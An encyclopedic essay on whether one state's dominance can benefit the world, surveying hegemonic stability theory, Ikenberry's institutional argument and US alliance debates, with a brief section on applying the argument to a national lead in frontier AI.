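# Benevolent hegemony: whether one state's dominance can be good for the world, and whether the case holds for AI

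## What benevolent hegemony means and how the argument runs

Benevolent hegemony is dominance by one state that, its defenders claim, leaves other states better off than they would be without it. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules of international relations without ruling other states directly. The usual examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States since 1945. Scholars such as Charles Kindleberger and Robert Gilpin developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and American foreign-policy writers proposed it as policy after the Cold War. Recently, people in and around the AI industry have used much the same reasoning to argue that the United States should lead in advanced AI.

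"Benevolent" is ambiguous in this debate. World Politics Review's *Hegemony Might Not Be All It's Cracked Up to Be* describes a common usage based on conduct, in which a dominant state is benevolent if it helps to found international institutions and malevolent if it takes military action against "rogue states". Defenders of hegemony need a claim about results, which can be good when conduct is harsh or bad when it is agreeable. A dominant navy might shell a pirate harbour and leave nearly every trading country richer, while a courteous, well-attended institution might have rules that move money toward its sponsor. Motives don't determine results either, since a state that protects shipping only for its own merchants still protects everyone else's.

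The claim is also a comparison, so its truth depends largely on the alternative. Robert Kagan, an American writer who defends US leadership, argues that the postwar decades would have been much less attractive without it. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *Hegemony and After* (2012), a review of Kagan's book and one other, objects that Kagan gives too little weight to the international institutions that helped keep order then. A postwar world with neither the United States nor those institutions looks grim, but it is less obvious that the world would have been much worse if the institutions had remained and only US dominance were missing.

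### Strongest, leading, ruling

"Unipolarity", "primacy", "hegemony" and "empire" mean different things, but writers on this subject often use them interchangeably, which makes the argument for benevolent hegemony look stronger than it is.

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) use the word only for material resources, and treat hegemony and empire as political relationships. They define a "pole" as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states can use to get their way, and that excels in every component of strength (population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and competent institutions). The only pole they found was the United States. In 2006 it produced 27.5 percent of world output at current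 prices and accounted for 46 percent of world military spending, while spending about 4 percent of its own output on its military. China accounted for 5.5 percent of world output and 4 percent of military spending. These figures are twenty years old, and political scientists now disagree about whether the world is still unipolar.

Even at their most lopsided, such numbers measure resources. They don't measure influence, which is whether other states do what the strongest one wants, or whether those states accept its position as legitimate. Robert Jervis writes in *Unipolarity* (2012) that calling the world unipolar neither praises American leadership nor accuses the United States of running an empire.

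The strongest state can decline to lead. The usual example is the United States between the world wars, which had the largest economy but stayed out of the League of Nations. It was not a unipole, meaning the only great power, because there were several others, but a unipole could make the same choice. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) describes three strategies for a unipole. It can try to preserve the existing borders, alignments and balance of power, try to revise at least one of them in its own favour, or disengage and let others change them. Monteiro adds that the United States has consistently pursued dominance since the Cold War, so there is no example yet of a disengaged unipole.

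Primacy is the policy of keeping one's own state the strongest. A blunt example is a planning document that Pentagon officials under Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, drafted in early 1992. Under the draft, the United States would use its power to "prevent the reemergence of a new rival", on former Soviet territory or elsewhere. After the draft was leaked to newspapers, the White House ordered Cheney to rewrite it, PBS reports. The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008) recounts the draft's history and reproduces the declassified text. A document like this sets out what a state wants for itself, and the claim that anyone else benefits needs a separate argument.

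A hegemon also sets and upholds rules. After 1945 the United States sponsored the International Monetary Fund, the postwar trade agreements and a set of military alliances, and most of the non-communist world lived by the resulting rules. The United States was not a unipole then because, as Monteiro points out, the Soviet Union's unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass balanced American power. So a state can lead a large part of the world even when there are two poles, and being the only pole does not guarantee that it will lead any of it.

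Definitions of hegemony vary. Monteiro reserves the term for a state that can control the external behaviour of all the others, a test the United States of the 1990s did not meet. Defenders of benevolent hegemony generally mean something weaker. *Uneven Polycentrism, Alliances, and Global Hegemony* (2019) is closer to their usage and places hegemony between primacy and imperial dominance.

An empire differs from a hegemon, roughly, in that it rules other peoples and does not let them leave. Rome governed and taxed its provinces and crushed the ones that tried to break away. When Charles de Gaulle pulled France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and told American troops to go, the United States withdrew them. The distinction is not always clear, though. Michael Doyle, a political scientist cited in an essay on E-International Relations, separates formal empire, which annexes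 territory, from informal empire, which does not. A hegemon that picks its allies' governments has moved well toward informal empire.

### Public goods, free riders and partiality

The case for a hegemon begins with a problem in the economics of public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from and that one user's enjoyment does not reduce for others. A sea lane free of pirates is a fair example, because every ship can use it and one more ship takes nothing from the rest. A club good can also be shared widely, but its supplier can exclude whom it likes. A promise of military protection is closer to a club good, because the protector chooses who receives it.

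Public goods attract free riders, who enjoy the good without helping to pay for it. Suppose that patrolling a strait against pirates costs 100 a year and that safe passage is worth 30 a year to each of ten trading states. Together they gain 300, so the patrol is worth running. But no single state will pay 100 to gain 30, and each would prefer the other nine to split the bill. Unless they can strike a bargain and enforce it, the strait goes unpatrolled. Now suppose one of the ten grows so large that safe passage is worth 120 to it. That state will run the patrol alone because it comes out 20 ahead, even if it cares nothing for the other nine, who get safe passage for free.

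Real politics is more complicated than the example of ten states and a strait, but Keohane counts the basic pattern among the few things that scholars know with confidence. Without leadership, each state tries to push the burden of adjusting to change onto others. With leadership, the followers have reasons to shirk, so the leader's costs tend to rise over time unless it finds ways to share them. The leader's voters also often prefer tax cuts or welfare benefits to spending on foreign policy. A hegemon can therefore become unwilling to bear the costs of leadership while it is still strong enough to lead.

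National partiality means that a state gives more weight to the interests of its own people than to those of foreigners. All governments do this to some degree, and most people expect them to. It becomes a problem when one government's decisions affect everybody. Suppose a measure would bring the hegemon's citizens a gain of 10 and foreigners a loss of 30. A government that weighed everyone equally would reject it, since the world as a whole would lose 20. But a government that gave foreign losses one fifth the weight of domestic ones would count the loss as only 6 and go ahead, without any malice. A hegemon that is partial in this ordinary way can still do more good than harm overall, but we can't infer that it does from its good intentions.

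### The argument in five premises

Its advocates rarely lay the argument out in full. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The world needs certain goods, such as open markets, safe sea lanes and the absence of war between great powers.
2. Without a dominant state, these goods go unsupplied, or states supply far too little of them.
3. This particular state, if dominant, would supply them.
4. What it takes for itself costs others less than they gain.
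5. Something keeps it from abusing its position.

So its dominance is justified.

The first two premises concern the world in general, so a Chinese or British writer could use them as readily as an American one. The other three concern a particular state and need evidence about that state. William Wohlforth's defence of American power, as Monteiro summarises it, combines both kinds of premise. Wohlforth argues that when one state is so far ahead, no other major power can hope to win a contest for leadership of the international system, so an old cause of war disappears. He also argues that the United States has both the means and the motive to maintain security institutions that calm local rivalries. His claim about the lead in power serves as premise 2, and his claim about motive serves as premise 3.

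Premise 4 is about the overall effect on other states, so it can be true even if a few of them are badly harmed. Someone who accepts it still has to decide whether that is good enough. Premise 5 is about the future. A state can meet premises 3 and 4 this year and stop doing so after an election, so the argument needs some reason to expect that it won't, or that others could respond if it did. That reason might be a constitution, a set of treaties, the power of rivals or the state's own character, and defenders of hegemony disagree a good deal about which.

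Critics of the argument often dispute different premises. The first premise is disputed least, because hardly anyone is against peace and trade. World-systems theorists do dispute it. They see the world economy as a rich core living off a poor periphery, and they argue that the "order" the hegemon supplies benefits the core, and that talk of what "the world" needs conceals this.

Institutionalists dispute premise 2, arguing that states can keep cooperating through shared rules and joint bodies after the dominant state has declined. In *Cooperation and International Regimes*, a chapter of *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane grants that American dominance played an important and perhaps crucial part in creating the postwar economic rules, but questions how relevant hegemonic cooperation is for the future. He has never rejected the premise outright, and in the 2012 review he calls leadership essential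 to cooperation and says that a leader exercises it most effectively through multilateral institutions. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about how dominant the leader has to be.

The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong questions premise 3. In his theory, other states follow a leader because it is moral and keeps its word, and strength alone guarantees neither. A more mundane objection to premise 3 is that the dominant state often supplies club goods, which it can grant to friends and withhold from everyone else.

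Critics who think that dominant states serve themselves first dispute premise 4. Their favourite example is the "exorbitant privilege" that the United States gets from issuing the dollar, the currency in which the rest of the world saves and borrows. The premise also matters to moral philosophers, who ask how far a state may favour its own citizens when its choices affect billions of people who cannot vote for its government.

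Two groups attack premise 5 for different reasons. Realists in the tradition of Kenneth Waltz, who explain state behaviour by the distribution of power, expect a state without rivals to misuse its freedom and overreach. Republican philosophers (named for an old theory of liberty, not the American party) object to domination, which is exposure to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. They think a hegemon that restrains itself out of decency fails premise 5 because it could stop restraining itself at any time, so they could reject the conclusion even if they accepted the other four premises.

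### The version for AI

The AI version keeps this structure but replaces general primacy with a lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. The goods in premise 1 become protection from dangerous uses of AI and a share in the medicine, science and wealth that the technology may bring. Premise 2 becomes the claim that without a clear leader, states will race one another and nobody will be able to enforce safety rules. Premises 3 to 5 become the claims that the United States, perhaps with its democratic allies, would use its lead to supply these goods, would take less than it gave, and would stay within bounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, have both argued along these lines. The strongest form adds that the lead could become permanent. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three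 main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its better systems to develop weapons and defences, until it can easily disarm any opponent. Unlike older arguments for hegemony, the doctrine also assumes that the leader can keep control of its own superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields.

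Those steps end in a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued over whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. One thought it may have. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

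## The economic theory: one dominant state supplies what others will not

The claim that the world will lack enough of certain goods unless one state dominates began as an explanation of the Great Depression. Charles Kindleberger was an American economic historian who had worked on the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme for postwar Europe. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), he argued that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because no country took charge of the world economy.

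### Kindleberger's stabiliser

Kindleberger thought that Britain had kept the world economy steady before 1914, and that it was still willing to do so after the First World War but could no longer afford it. Perry Mehrling's *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015) quotes the revised edition of his book, which says that between 1929 and 1931 Britain "could not act as a stabilizer, and the United States would not", though the United States could afford to. Governments instead tried to protect their own economies by raising tariffs, devaluing their currencies and hoarding gold. Each step took sales or gold from other countries, which then did the same. Kindleberger drew the resulting fall in trade as a spiral, with the monthly imports of 75 countries, measured in gold dollars, shrinking from about 3 billion in January 1929 to just under 1 billion in January 1933. Falling prices account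 for much of that drop, though the quantity of goods traded also fell sharply.

In 1973 he gave the stabiliser three jobs:

- keeping its market fairly open to distress goods, meaning goods that producers elsewhere have to sell at almost any price;
- lending abroad for long periods, and lending more when business is slack (counter-cyclical lending);
- lending freely in a financial crisis, as a central bank does for its own country's banks.

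He later added two more: keeping exchange rates fairly stable and getting governments to coordinate their economic policies. The United States then did close to the opposite. Its lending abroad began to dry up in 1928, when the New York stock market was drawing money home, and in 1930 Congress raised tariffs.

These jobs cost the country that does them. If it keeps its market open in a slump, its producers lose sales to imports, while exporters everywhere benefit from steadier world demand. Kindleberger therefore treated stability as a public good. A small country that opened its market would bear the cost without stopping the slump, so it waits for others to act. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, a history of the debate, quotes the conclusion that made Kindleberger's book famous, that for the world economy to be stable "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

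Robert Keohane, who did not accept this theory, coined its usual name, hegemonic stability theory, in 1980. DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, remembers his old teacher Kindleberger using "hegemony" in the 1973 book, but the passage that sets out the theory uses "leadership". Kindleberger preferred that word because he associated "hegemony" with force and pressure. He distinguished leadership from dominance in *Dominance and leadership in the international economy* (1978), an essay he also published in a political science journal in 1981. A leader in his sense persuades others to follow and takes on "an undue share of the burdens of the system".

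In Kindleberger's theory the leader is benevolent by definition, because it contributes more than its share. Cohen suspects that Kindleberger's years in government had a lot to do with this, and calls the theory "the Marshall Plan writ large". Kindleberger was less certain about the evidence than his slogan suggests. In *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), he allowed that the growth of economic knowledge, as well as American leadership, might explain why the aftermath of the Second World War went much better than that of the First. Both changed between 1919 and 1945, so comparing the two periods cannot separate their effects.

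### Gilpin's self-interested hegemon

Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, accepted most of Kindleberger's conclusion but disagreed about the motive. In an interview that Cohen quotes, Gilpin recalled that he and fellow political scientist Stephen Krasner thought the United States wanted an open world economy for its own benefit, whereas Kindleberger saw it as pursuing "cosmopolitan goals".

Gilpin set out the full theory in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A state that comes out of a great war far ahead of the rest writes the rules to suit itself. Others go along partly because it is strong and partly because they gain from the order too. But the dominant state pays for large armed forces, for aid to allies and for keeping its market open to their goods, and Gilpin argued that these costs tend to grow faster than its economy. Meanwhile, latecomers catch up because they can copy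 its technology without having paid to invent it. Eventually a rising state expects to gain more than it would lose by changing the rules, and it pushes for new ones, which in Gilpin's reading of history usually led to war.

Unlike Kindleberger's version, this one does not need a generous hegemon, which helps the case for benevolent hegemony. In 1987, Gilpin thought that American dominance had perhaps been self-serving but had still benefited the world by holding back protectionism and managing financial crises. But other states get these benefits only as long as supplying them is in the hegemon's interest.

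The postwar monetary system, known as Bretton Woods, is an example of a hegemon weakening itself. As Eichengreen (1987) describes in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and other countries built up dollars as reserves. The United States also earned returns from issuing the currency. Growing world trade required more reserves every year, but the supply of gold grew slowly, so most of the new reserves had to be dollars and other currencies. From 1965 foreign governments held more claims on the United States than it had gold to cover. The more dollars the United States supplied, the less believable its promise became, and in 1971 it stopped exchanging them for gold.

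But the decline Gilpin described is not inevitable. Webb and Krasner (1989) found in *Hegemonic stability theory* that American output fell from 57.7 percent of the total for the advanced market economies in 1953 to 40.4 percent in 1970, then barely changed, reaching 39.8 percent in 1986. Much of the early fall happened because Europe and Japan were recovering from the war.

### Working the logic with numbers

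Kindleberger's reasoning about free riders follows Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson, an economist, thought that a group can escape the free-rider problem if at least one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost by itself, as the largest trading state did in the example of the strait. He called this a "privileged group".

Suppose a public good costs 60 and is worth 100 to the world. A state will supply it alone only if it gets more than 60 percent of the benefit. A state with a 65 percent share pays 60 and gets 65 back, a gain of 5, while the others get the remaining 35 for free. A state with a 40 percent share would lose 20 by paying alone, so it doesn't, and the world goes without a good worth 40 more than it costs.

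Kindleberger concluded from this that the world needs a state with something like the 65 percent share. Duncan Snidal pointed out that two smaller states could cover the cost together. If one has a 40 percent share and the other 25 percent, they get 65 between them, which is more than the cost of 60. The larger could pay 37 and the smaller 23, leaving them 3 and 2 ahead. Each would still rather let the other pay, so the bargain holds only if each makes its payment depend on the other's. That is feasible with two states, or five, because everyone notices if one drops out, but it is much harder with a hundred.

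Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argues that the theory depends on two assumptions: that the issues at stake are public goods, and that states cannot act collectively. In his model without the second assumption, a hegemon's decline can even improve matters, because other states become large enough to have a reason to contribute. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agree that cooperation need not vanish when a hegemon declines, but they call Snidal's defence of the point "ill-founded" and propose a different model.

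The arithmetic also shows that a hegemon can supply a real public good and still do harm. Suppose the state with the 65 percent share supplies the good and then levies 40 from the others. They gain 35 from the good and pay 40, so they are 5 worse off than if the good did not exist. The hegemon gets 65 plus 40, less the cost of 60, and is 45 ahead.

| Arrangement | Net gain to those who supply the good | Net gain to everyone else |
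|---|---|---|
| State with a 65% share pays alone | 5 | 35 |
| State with a 40% share pays alone | −20 | 60 |
| States with 40% and 25% shares pay jointly | 5 | 35 |
| State with a 65% share pays, then levies 40 from the rest | 45 | −5 |

The world gains 40 in every row, so showing that a hegemon's order has made the world richer doesn't show who got the money. Any levy up to 35 leaves the others as a group no worse off, and it isn't obviously unfair to ask them to pay something. A levy above 35 leaves them worse off as a group and is tribute. Because the hegemon can't exclude the others from a public good, it has to collect the levy by threatening something else, such as their access to its market, its loans or its protection. Snidal calls this the "coercive" strand of the theory and contrasts it with the "benevolent" one.

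Eichengreen doubts that a hegemon would punish states that cheat. To illustrate his reason with made-up numbers, suppose countries have fixed their currencies to gold and one of them devalues. Its exports become cheaper, which wins it output worth 20 from the rest, but the disruption to the system costs 100, shared among all countries in proportion to their size. A country with a tenth of world output bears 10 of that cost and comes out 10 ahead. The hegemon, with the other nine tenths, loses the 20 and bears 90 of the cost. It could win back the 20 by devaluing in turn, but a second disruption would cost it another 90, so it does not retaliate. If there were instead two countries of equal size, the first to devalue would gain 20 but bear 50 of the cost, so neither would devalue first.

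In this model, a system of similar-sized countries is the most stable, which is a problem for a theory that attributes stability to dominance. Eichengreen adds two qualifications. First, the hegemon could bribe the small country to cooperate, and the larger the hegemon, the more likely it is to prefer bribes to punishment. This resembles the Marshall Plan more than it resembles a world policeman. Second, small countries may depend more on trade, in which case a disruption would hurt them more than their size suggests and they would have less reason to cheat.

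The argument so far assumes that the good is public. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), Joanne Gowa reports that critics dispute this for free trade, the theory's usual example, because a government can cut its tariffs for some countries and keep them for others. Webb and Krasner cite the Tokyo Round trade talks of the 1970s, whose new codes on non-tariff barriers benefited only the governments that signed them. An open market is then closer to a club good, and access to an advanced AI system may be too. This makes free riding less of a problem, but it also weakens the claim that only a hegemon would supply the good, and it gives the hegemon leverage over states that want access.

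### Keohane's reply

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) considers what happens when no single state has enough at stake to supply the good alone. He argued that institutions would make a bargain among several states hold. He had begun this work in an earlier article, *The demand for international regimes* (1982), which explains the number and strength of such institutions by the rational calculations of the states that want them.

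In the example above, the states with 40 and 25 percent shares together come out only 5 ahead. Suppose that agreeing who pays what and checking that both pay costs them 8. The bargain then fails, although both want the good. If a standing institution cuts that cost to 2, they go ahead and have 3 left over. Keohane thought institutions lower the cost of bargaining in several ways. They give governments a regular place to bargain, so each deal doesn't start from nothing. They collect information about who is keeping the rules. They also bring the same governments together every year, so a government that expects to need the others later has a reason not to cheat them now.

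Keohane also thought such institutions are harder to set up than to maintain, so he could credit American dominance with helping to create the postwar rules and still think the rules could last after that dominance ended.

Kindleberger was sceptical of joint management. Mehrling reads him as believing that several competing currencies make the system unstable, and that cooperation between finance ministers or central banks is not enough. His worry is reasonable, because a bank run leaves little time for eight governments to agree on their shares. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* offers a compromise in which a few great powers act together as a "group hegemon", provided an institution ties them closely enough to stop them reneging when it suits them.

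Evidence from the 1960s supports both sides. When currencies in the Bretton Woods system came under threat, the United States and other rich countries in the Group of Ten rescued them together. They also formed a pool to sell gold and hold its price at $35 an ounce. According to Eichengreen, the pool sold $3 billion of gold between Britain's devaluation in November 1967 and the closing of the gold market in March 1968, and $2.2 billion of it was American. The members cooperated, as Keohane would expect, but the United States, the largest member, supplied nearly three quarters of the gold.

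### What the historical record supports

Scholars have tested the theory mainly on trade and on money.

Krasner's 1976 study is the best-known test of the theory on trade. He divided the years from 1820 to the 1970s into six periods and asked whether trade was most open when one state was dominant and rising. He measured openness by the ratio of trade to national income, by tariffs, and by how much trade stayed within regions that linked rich countries to poorer ones. His theory explained three of the six periods. It did not explain the years between the wars, when the United States was already the largest economy but trade became less open. Kindleberger can fairly reply that the stabiliser must be willing as well as able, but this makes the theory harder to refute, because a supporter can blame any period of disorder under a dominant state on a lack of will.

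Webb and Krasner's figures on trade as a share of output show a mixed record for the British period too. Between the 1840s and the 1880s, when Britain led the world economy, the ratio rose from 26 to 49 percent in Britain and from 13 to 34 percent in Germany, as the theory predicts. But as Britain's lead shrank before the First World War, the ratio kept rising, to 38 percent in Germany and from 26 to 34 percent in Italy. Webb and Krasner warn that figures from different periods are not strictly comparable, so small changes don't mean much, but the figures do not show trade falling as a share of output as Britain declined.

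Eichengreen tests the theory on the gold standard before 1914, the monetary system between the wars, and Bretton Woods. For each, he asks whether a dominant economy helped set the system up, run it, and keep it from collapsing.

Britain did not act as the lender of last resort that Kindleberger's theory calls for, even under the gold standard before 1914, which is supposed to be its great success. The Bank of England could draw in money from around the world by raising its interest rate, and other central banks adjusted to it, but in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank would have been the one asking for a loan. When it raised its rate, the central banks of continental Europe raised theirs to protect their own gold, and money drained out of Latin America and other poorer regions, where most of the period's currency crises took place. Eichengreen concludes that a "collective hegemony"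 of European financial centres ran the system, and that only those centres enjoyed its stability.

The years between the world wars are the theory's best evidence, as Eichengreen accepts. The central banks in London, Paris and New York each raised interest rates to attract gold from the others. These increases mostly cancelled out and left credit tight everywhere. Between 1928 and 1932 France's share of the world's gold reserves rose from 13 to 28 percent, and by the end of 1932 France and the United States together held nearly 63 percent. A single dominant central bank might have prevented this competition for gold.

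It is less clear that a stabiliser's loans would have stopped the crisis of 1931, in which Britain abandoned the gold standard. Britain quickly borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris, and countries in trouble received about $1 billion in all, roughly a tenth of the world's short-term international debt, but this was not enough. A much larger loan might have ended the run on the pound if it was only a panic, but would only have bought time if Britain's finances were unsound.

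Economic historians have since moved further from Kindleberger, and most now see the gold standard itself as a central cause of the Depression, because it forced countries that were losing gold to tighten credit during a slump. Countries that left gold early generally recovered sooner, and they did not need a hegemon's help to leave. So part of the damage Kindleberger blamed on missing leadership came from bad rules that governments were slow to abandon.

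Bretton Woods fits the theory well in its first decade. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Europe $11.6 billion through the Marshall Plan, and it accepted European and Japanese exports even when their governments subsidised them. No other country could have done this. But even then the United States made concessions. In the 1944 negotiations Britain, nearly bankrupt and dependent on American money, won members the right to devalue when their economies were badly out of balance and to control capital flows.

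The period after the 1970s ought to show whether Kindleberger or Keohane was right. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had all predicted in that decade that the world economy would become less open as American power declined, but it became more open. From 1970 to 1987 trade rose from 11 to 22 percent of output in the United States and from 40 to 58 percent in West Germany. World trade grew 1.45 times as fast as output in the 1960s and still 1.38 times as fast between 1980 and 1987. Tariffs fell so low that they hardly mattered among rich countries. Openness did not collapse, although exchange rates and oil prices became less stable, and between 1980 and 1983 the share of American manufactured imports facing barriers other than tariffs rose from 6 to 13 percent.

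The order's survival would support Keohane's argument if American dominance had ended, but it hadn't. The United States was still by far the largest economy, and its relative decline had levelled off. During the debt crisis of the early 1980s it kept its market open and gave emergency finance to the main debtors, much as Kindleberger's stabiliser should. Susan Strange, a British scholar, had said at the time that America's lost hegemony was a "myth", and in 2000 Keohane conceded that she had been right and that he should have listened to her. The evidence of those decades fits both the claim by the theory's supporters that the order survived because the United States remained dominant and the claim by Keohane's supporters that institutions did much to sustain it.

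DeLong argues that the United States held economic hegemony from 1945 to 2020 and has since lost it, chiefly because other governments no longer trust it to follow through. He does not expect China to take its place. His essay is a polemic against the Trump administration, and other scholars would dispute the dates. But if he is even roughly right, the coming years may provide a cleaner test of the theory by showing how well trade rules and financial rescues work without a state willing to lead.

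### What survives

Hardly anyone now defends the theory in its simple form, in which dominance is both necessary and sufficient for a stable world economy. Cohen credits a 1993 review by David Lake with more or less ending the debate. Lake separated the question of how states come to supply stability from that of which states want open trade, and warned against throwing away the theory's insight that a world economy rests on political foundations.

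The free-rider problem is real, and a state with a large enough stake will sometimes solve it for everyone. The postwar years are the clearest case. The argument for a dominant state is stronger for founding a set of rules, and for rescues too large for anyone else to finance, than for running the system day to day. A few large states with a working institution can do that. Eichengreen thinks cases like the postwar one are rare, because the leading state has to be very far ahead of its rivals. He also advises against designing a monetary system around a dominant state, since dominance does not last and the system would end with it.

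The second premise of the argument for benevolent hegemony is therefore true in some circumstances but false in general. A defender has to show that a small group of states could not supply the good together. Even then, the economic theory gives no reason to expect the dominant state to stop at a levy of 35.

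## The liberal defence: American primacy bound by institutions

The economic theory does not explain why a dominant state would stop at a levy the others can tolerate. The American political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a dominant state does better in the long run if it accepts limits on its own power, because other states will then follow it without constant threats and bribes. If he is right, he has explained what keeps a hegemon from abusing its position, which is the hardest part of the case for benevolent hegemony to make.

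### A bargain struck after a victory

In *After Victory* (2000), Ikenberry begins with a state that has just won a great war and finds itself far stronger than everyone else. It can use that strength to win each dispute as it comes up, or it can go home and leave the others to their quarrels. It can also try to turn a temporary advantage into an order that the others will support. This last course is difficult, because the weaker states fear that the victor will dominate them or abandon them. Ikenberry thinks it can calm these fears with a trade:

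1. While it is still strong enough to do as it likes, the leading state accepts rules and joint bodies that limit how it uses its power.
2. The weaker states accept its lead and join, because the rules make domination and abandonment less likely.
3. Governments build their policies around the institutions, which makes the institutions harder to replace.
4. When the leading state's advantage shrinks, the rules it favoured are still in force.

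A hypothetical example shows why both sides might agree to rules. Suppose the leader and the rest share gains of 100 a year, but without agreed rules they waste 20 of that fighting over the division. For ten years the leader is strong enough to take 60 and leave the others 20. Then its lead shrinks, and for the next twenty years it gets 30 while they get 50. Over the thirty years each side collects 1,200. If they instead agree at the start on rules that end the fighting and give the leader 45 a year and the others 55, the leader collects 1,350 and the others 1,650. The leader gives up 150 during its strong decade and gains 300 afterwards.

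The trade makes sense only for a leader that expects to decline and cares about what happens afterwards. A government that looks only ten years ahead refuses to bind itself, because it can take 600 unbound and only 450 bound. A government that expects its lead to be permanent, as a state far ahead in AI might, also refuses. Other states also have to believe that the leader will keep taking 45 in the years when it could take 60.

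Ikenberry names two conditions that make such a bargain easier. The first is a very large gap in power, since a leader far ahead can give up short-term gains and weaker states badly want protection from it. The second is that the leader is a democracy. Democracies debate their policies in public, so foreign governments can see a change coming and lobby against it, and their promises tend to be harder to reverse quietly.

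He compares the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winners can't use their victory to shut it out for good. International institutions are constitutional to the extent that they "limit the returns to power" in the same way. A hegemon that rules by coercion alone provides no such limits, and most real orders fall between these two extremes.

### The settlement after 1945

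Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO, and alliances in Asia, including one with Japan. Ikenberry thinks no great power had ever tried to put so much of a postwar order into institutions. Britain had done far less to build institutions in the nineteenth century.

NATO dealt with both fears he describes. American troops stationed in Germany made it harder for the United States to abandon Europe, and a joint command reassured West Germany's neighbours when West Germany rearmed. For the Marshall Plan, the Americans asked European governments to draw up a common recovery programme, and they set up a joint organisation that helped divide the money. At Bretton Woods, even a nearly bankrupt Britain won concessions.

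The terms also left the United States plenty of freedom. If an enemy attacks one NATO member, the treaty commits each of the others to take "such action as it deems necessary", and since 1969 any member has been free to leave on a year's notice. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has enough votes to block the biggest decisions alone. Ikenberry writes that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible", though he thinks the institutions inevitably set some limits on it too. He also describes the order as partly unplanned. In Democracy Journal's *A World of Our Making*, he writes that the United States set out to make its surroundings friendlier and "then found itself creating and running an international order".

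Ikenberry's best evidence comes from the end of the Cold War. Many realists expected NATO to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone, and expected Germany and Japan to start competing with the United States for power. Neither happened in the decade that followed. He also argues that Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit Soviet weakness. But the size of the American lead, which Wohlforth emphasises, would explain the calm of the 1990s more simply. Both the institutions and the lead were present throughout the decade, so the events of those years can't show which of them kept the allies cooperating with the United States.

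Ikenberry developed the argument in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011). In its opening chapter, *Crisis of the Old Order*, he calls the United States the "owner and operator" of the postwar order. The United States supplied security and open markets in return for special privileges, while weaker states got regular access to American decision-making. The book's title refers to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who imagined people handing power to a sovereign in exchange for safety. Ikenberry thinks Western Europe, and later East Asia, did something similar. The comparison is odd for a theory of restraint, because Hobbes's sovereign makes no promises to its subjects.

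By then Ikenberry was also worried about the incentives. During the Cold War the United States needed its allies against the Soviet Union. Afterwards it needed them less, and its power looked more threatening to them. He quotes Jacques Chirac, then president of France, as saying that a community "with only one dominant power is always a dangerous one". After the attacks of September 2001, the United States resisted the restraints of the order it had built. *Crisis of the Old Order* nevertheless ends fairly hopefully. Ikenberry expected that if Americans saw their lead shrinking, they would have more reason to renegotiate the bargain and share authority, as the leader in the numerical example would.

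### Do American alliances keep the peace?

A separate argument, based on security, does not depend on whether institutions restrain the United States. In *Don't Come Home, America* (2012/13), Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth defend a policy they call "deep engagement", in which the United States keeps its security commitments and its forces in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East, and continues to lead the main international institutions. Their opponents favour "restraint", which a Cato Institute forum on the dispute summed up as fewer military commitments and wars. The best known include Barry Posen, John Mearsheimer, Christopher Layne and Stephen Walt.

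The argument rests on the security dilemma. When two neighbours can't be sure of each other's intentions, each arms for its own protection and frightens the other into arming more. An American security guarantee allows Japan, for instance, to keep smaller forces and go without nuclear weapons, which gives China less to fear from Japan. The guarantee also deters China from attacking.

The guarantor can also restrain its allies. As the United States cut back its commitments in Asia at the end of the Vietnam War, South Korea began working toward a nuclear weapon and arranged to buy a plutonium plant from France. In 1975 the United States pressed it to cancel the deal and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later that year South Korea indicated it would have to resume the work if it lost American nuclear protection. Brooks and colleagues also cite Taiwan, where the George W. Bush administration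 warned China against an unprovoked attack and Taiwan against provocative steps toward independence.

Brooks and colleagues argue that if the Americans left, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia might all consider building nuclear weapons, and each new arsenal would put pressure on the neighbours. Some advocates of restraint follow Kenneth Waltz in thinking that nuclear weapons make states cautious. Brooks and colleagues reply that this requires nearly every nuclear government to be rational, well organised and averse to risk, which is less likely with twenty or forty of them than with nine.

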